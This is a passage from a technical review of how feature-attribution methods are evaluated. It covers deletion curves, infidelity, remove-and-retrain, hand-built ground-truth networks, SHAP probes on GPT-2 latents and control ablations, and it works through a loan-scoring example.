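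Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, take the circularity to its conclusion by training a network to produce rankings with good curves. They trained it with zeros, blurring and noise as replacements, then tested it with zeros and blurring. Its average score, insertion area minus deletion area, was 0.494 over four image classifiers, against 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients. On one classifier it also came first under all three rules separately. That is a success if good curves are the goal, but it isn't independent evidence of what the classifiers rely on, because the test had become the training objective. (The method still came only fifth on one of the four classifiers.)

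Even a well-chosen rule leaves two further problems. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that the curves don't check whether an altered image produces its output through the same internal pathway as the original. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that related tests on language models can penalise some methods unfairly, because the tests remove different amounts of information depending on each method's scores.

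### Predicting unseen ablations

A stricter test uses the scores' numerical values. In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) draw many random sets of features, all of the same size. For each set, they add up the scores and record how far the output falls when they ablate the whole set. They measure faithfulness as the correlation between the summed scores and the drops in output. COAR's held-out correlations are a similar measure.

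A high correlation doesn't show that the predicted changes have the right size or sign, though. In the loan example, ablating A and B together lowers the output by 3, while ablating A and C, or B and C, raises it by 1. For these three pairs, the leave-one-out scores add up to 0, −1 and −1, and the Shapley values to 5, 2.5 and 2.5. Both sets of sums have a correlation of 1 with the falls in output, counting a rise as a negative fall. Yet the leave-one-out scores predict no change for A and B, and the Shapley values predict a fall of 2.5 for each of the other two pairs.

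Infidelity, a measure that Sarpong and Commey describe in a more general form, does penalise such errors. For ablations it is

infidelity = average, over random sets R, of [ (sum of the scores in R) − (v(all) − v(all without R)) ]²

The table gives this average for the loan example, separately for each number of features removed. The last row shows the scores with the lowest total squared error over all seven possible removals.

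| Scores for A, B, C | One removed | Two removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out: 0, 0, −1 | 0 | 3 | 36 |
| Shapley: 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Best overall fit: 1.5, 1.5, −1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 9 |

Each row of the table does best on a different test. Scores from sampled ablation have an advantage, as COAR's did, on new masks drawn the same way as those used to fit them. Testing on such masks can reveal sampling error and interactions between features, but checking whether the scores apply more widely requires masks drawn at other keep rates or with another replacement rule.

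A fitted model can predict well and still give wrong values for quantities derived from it. In *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution*, Delbianco and Tohmé (2026) studied a forecaster of retail orders with 15 features, few enough to run all 32,768 feature sets. They measured how much the forecasts vary when only the features in a set vary, then fitted models with pairwise interactions to the results. These models explained about 90% of the variance on held-out sets. The researchers also used them to estimate the nucleolus, a relative of the least core that divides credit so that the most under-credited groups of features fall short by as little as possible. The pairwise models' estimates of the nucleolus shares, which sum to 1, were off by about 0.18, while models with some three-way interactions came within 0.02. The pairwise models missed because their nucleolus always equals their Shapley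 value, whereas the forecaster's true nucleolus differed from its Shapley value.

### Remove and retrain

The best-known attempt to keep off-distribution inputs out of the test is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Deletion curves were already common when Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced it in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They rank the pixels of every training and test image with the method under test, replace the top-ranked share with the average color, and train new networks from scratch on the altered images. A larger drop in the new networks' accuracy indicates a better ranking.

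An experiment with ResNet-50 shows why retraining matters. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of ImageNet test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, but a network trained on such images reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed, and the original network's accuracy fell mostly because the images were unfamiliar.

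Under this test, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a third gradient method did no better than a random ranking, and usually did worse, although all three had appeared to work without retraining. Two other methods did far better than random. Both compute gradients for many noisy copies of an image, then one averages the squares of those gradients and the other takes their variance.

ROAR removes one confusion but introduces another, because the retrained network is not the one that produced the scores. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a fall in accuracy very likely means the removed pixels were informative to the original network. Steady accuracy doesn't show that the pixels were uninformative, because a retrained network can switch to a duplicate of what was removed. For the loan network that reads only the applicant's salary figure, ROAR gives a correct explanation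 the same poor mark as one that wrongly names the employer's figure. *GANMEX* (2020) likewise describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves that a ranking can improve its ROAR score while losing all information about the network. In the paper's example, an input has two random bits, and the label equals the first. An explanation marks one bit or the other as important, depending on the network. Replacing this explanation with a rule that always marks the first bit, regardless of the network, improves the score because removing that bit always removes the information needed to predict the label.

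Song and colleagues found a similar effect in a data set of bird photographs. They removed 90% of each image without using a network to choose the pixels. After retraining, accuracy was 62.0% when they had removed scattered random pixels and 5.3% when they had removed one random rectangle. ROAR therefore gives better results for rankings whose top pixels form solid blocks. Blurring the score maps can't add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons.

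### Networks with planted answers

Researchers can compare scores with the truth if they decide in advance what a network uses. They usually do this by planting a feature in the training data, but the network may not learn to use it. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a data set of two images, each with one object in the center and another at the edge. A trained network classified both images correctly. It still did so when shown only the edge objects, but it did no better than chance when shown only the central ones. A researcher who assumed that the network also used the central objects would have marked a correct explanation wrong.

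Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights by hand. Their main network classifies images of colored patches on a plain background by which color covers the most pixels. Its first layers detect a fixed list of colors, the next layers count the pixels of each color, and the last step turns the counts into probabilities. Every pixel of the winning color raises that color's probability, every pixel of a rival color lowers it, and background pixels have no effect. The network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, so it is similar in size to a small trained classifier.

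They compared each method's scores with the true map using F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of highlighted pixels that are important with the share of important pixels that are highlighted. A method needed an F1 of 0.5 to pass.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP (a fast approximation to Shapley values) | Passed when sign was ignored, failed on positive and negative pixels separately |
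| LIME | Passed or failed depending on how software had divided the image into regions |
| Integrated Gradients, single-feature ablation | Passed with the true background color as replacement, failed with black |
| GradCAM and two mask-based methods | Passed on positive pixels, which are all they aim to find |

The true background was an almost black grey, with a value of 20 out of 255 in each color channel. That small difference in the replacement color changed the result from a pass to a failure.

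Next, they made the network behave more like a trained one. In this version, any color outside the expected list activates extra channels that feed into the counts at random. The network behaves the same on the designed images, but unfamiliar colors now cause unpredictable outputs. Since the right answer was known, they could check whether each test ranked the attribution methods in the correct order. The table gives the rank correlations.

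| Test | Original network | With unpredictable response to new colors |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Random sets of pixels | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The last row, a version of the correlation that Bhatt and colleagues use, held up best. Insertion became useless, which fits Picard and colleagues' finding that most of its score comes from unfamiliar images.

Passing the test on this network is little evidence that a method handles redundant features, because the network only adds up pixels before the final step. Testing for this requires a network built to contain duplicate features. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), a more recent proposal, uses interventions to define each feature's correct score. This allows more varied tests, but the correct scores then depend on the intervention, and the test favors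 methods that intervene in the same way.

### SHAP scores inside GPT-2

Trained language models have no planted answers, so researchers compare scores with the measured effects of interventions. Xie and Al-Moubayed did this for GPT-2 small in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026). They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations of layer 7 into 32,768 latents. They then trained two probes on the latents, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict whether a sentence from a film review is positive. They computed SHAP scores for the probes and focused on 116 latents that the linear probe used and that were active in at least 5% of sentences.

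The interventions took place in the language model itself. The researchers either set a latent to zero (ablation) or increased it (steering), and recorded how GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. These are the rank correlations between the SHAP scores and the effects of steering:

| | Linear probe | Neural probe |
|---|---|---|
| Importance (size of effect) | 0.256 | 0.279 |
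| Direction (sign of effect) | −0.054 | −0.157 |

The correlations for importance are weak but statistically significant, and those for direction are indistinguishable from zero. But SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed with each other on the neural probe, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. These results support Xie and Al-Moubayed's conclusion that agreement between methods is no substitute for intervention.

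SHAP explained the probes, while the interventions measured effects in GPT-2, so the low correlations between the two don't show that SHAP failed to explain the probes. A probe can use a latent that GPT-2's later layers ignore, and even a perfect explanation of that probe would disagree with the interventions. For the linear probe, the SHAP scores are exact, so sampling error can't be the reason for the low correlations. Applying the same interventions to the probes would have separated errors in the scores from differences between the probes and GPT-2.

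The result for direction has another likely cause. Each latent's score was an average over 2,000 sentences. For the linear probe, that average equals the probe's weight times the difference between the latent's mean activation in those sentences and its mean in 100 background sentences. Both sets were random samples from the same collection, so the difference and its sign are mostly due to chance. The average would therefore give a nearly random direction even if the score for every individual sentence were perfect. The probe's own weights, which don't have this problem, had a directional correlation of 0.410. In a separate ablation test on individual sentences, SHAP scores also did slightly better than zero, at 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural one, counting only active latents.

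Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences in known ways, by deleting the only emotional word or by adding a short emotional clause. They tested whether the latents whose activation changed had higher scores than randomly chosen others. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a changed latent outranks an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. AUROC was 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions, so the model was responding to them. The researchers suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many latents.

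The result for insertions is less impressive than it looks, because scores averaged over many sentences also reached 0.792, even though they don't change with the sentence being explained. Every added clause had the form "it was" plus an emotional word, so one fixed list of latents could do well on all of them.

### Subtracting the effect of a control

An ablation changes the output partly because any disturbance to the input has some effect. Han and Kim (2026) measure this effect and subtract it in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*. They studied two networks, one convolutional and one transformer, that estimate from ultrasound video how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Researchers usually judge score maps for such networks by how much the maps overlap with an expert's outline of the left ventricle, the heart's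 main pumping chamber. By that standard the two networks were similar, with overlaps of 4.20 times chance for the convolutional network and 3.55 times chance for the transformer.

To find out whether the networks used the ventricle, Han and Kim filled it with pixels drawn at random from elsewhere in the ultrasound image. They did the same to a control region of equal area, and computed

u = |change in estimate after replacing the ventricle| − |change after replacing the control|

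Replacing the ventricle moved the convolutional network's estimate 6.0 times as much as replacing the control did, and the transformer's only 2.0 times as much. In 62% of the transformer's cases, neither the ventricle nor the region that the score map highlighted had a clear effect, compared with 13% for the convolutional network. Two independent batches of random replacements gave very similar results, with reliabilities between 0.90 and 0.98.

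Overlap also failed to identify the videos in which a network depended most on the ventricle. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale, it scored 0.67 for the convolutional network and 0.52 for the transformer, which is barely better than guessing. A separate test of the convolutional design on children's scans gave similar results, with a ratio of 3.4 and a score of 0.70.

The result depended on how many frames the ablation covered, as well as on the control. Experts outline the ventricle in only two frames of each video. When Han and Kim replaced the ventricle in just those two frames, the transformer's estimate moved no more than it did for the control (0.0173 against 0.0182). Replacing it in all 32 frames showed that the transformer relied on it. With only two frames replaced, the other 30 had still supplied the same information, like the copies in the salary example.

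For the same reason, the 62% figure doesn't prove that the transformer ignores both regions in those videos. Either region might be enough without the other, and ablating them together would test that. The control is also imperfect because it matched the ventricle's area but consisted of randomly chosen grid cells, which need not form one solid patch. Song and colleagues' results with rectangles suggest that a solid patch removes more information than scattered pieces, so part of the sixfold ratio could come from this difference in shape.

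### A protocol for one estimate

Suppose random ablation with a keep rate of 0.5, which replaces removed fields with blanks, gives the guarantor in the loan example a score of −0.25. A loan officer concludes that the guarantor is hurting the application. Five steps would test that claim.

The officer wants to know whether this applicant's score would rise if the guarantor withdrew and nothing else changed. The relevant context is the complete form. The prediction, written down before any new runs, is that the score will rise. A question about forms with many missing fields would need a different prediction.

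**Varying the keep rate and the replacement rule.** The guarantor's score turns positive at keep rates below 0.42. A change of sign between 0.9 and 1 would count against the claim, but this one doesn't, because forms with most fields missing are irrelevant to the question. Next, the officer fills the missing fields from random real applications. If half of these have a guarantor and all have a salary figure, as assumed earlier, the score is −0.5 at every keep rate. This is half the leave-one-out effect because half of the replacements also contain a guarantor. The score stays negative, and the positive scores depended on forms with no salary, which nobody submits. If the sign had flipped under this rule, blank fields could have caused the original score.

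A control ablation shows how much of an effect comes from blanking any field. Blanking the guarantor field raises the complete form's score by 1. The officer should also blank several fields of similar size that ought not to matter, such as a branch code, in the same contexts. If those raise the score by 0.9 on average, the network is mostly reacting to blanks, and only 0.1 of the rise can be attributed to the guarantor field. The claim that the network relies on this field fails if its effect lies within the range of the control effects. Controls for an image patch should match its shape and area, and controls for a network component should come from the same layer.

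The fitted scores should predict outputs for new masks, including masks at a keep rate of 0.9 and masks that remove suspected duplicates together. Here they predict that removing the guarantor from the full form will raise the score by 0.25, but the true rise is 1. The direction is right but the size is far too small, so the officer shouldn't quote −0.25 as the guarantor's effect on the full form. It also helps to repeat the predictions with the scores shuffled among the features. If the shuffled scores predict equally well, the originals contain no useful information about which feature does what. An analyst who corrects the outputs with a calibrator such as MCal should also run this test on the uncorrected outputs.

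Another test is to edit a real input. Many applicants have no guarantor, so removing this applicant's guarantor from the form leaves an ordinary input. The network gives it 6 instead of 5, which confirms the claim for this applicant. A result of 4 would have refuted the claim, even if the scores had done well in the earlier steps. A claim about applicants in general needs the same edit on many forms. For photographs, the equivalent is to shoot the same scene with and without the object. For text, someone can rewrite the passage naturally, though this may change more than the feature in question. Some claims can't be tested this way. For example, every real application has at least one salary figure, so a score that depends on both being absent can be tested only against other ablations.
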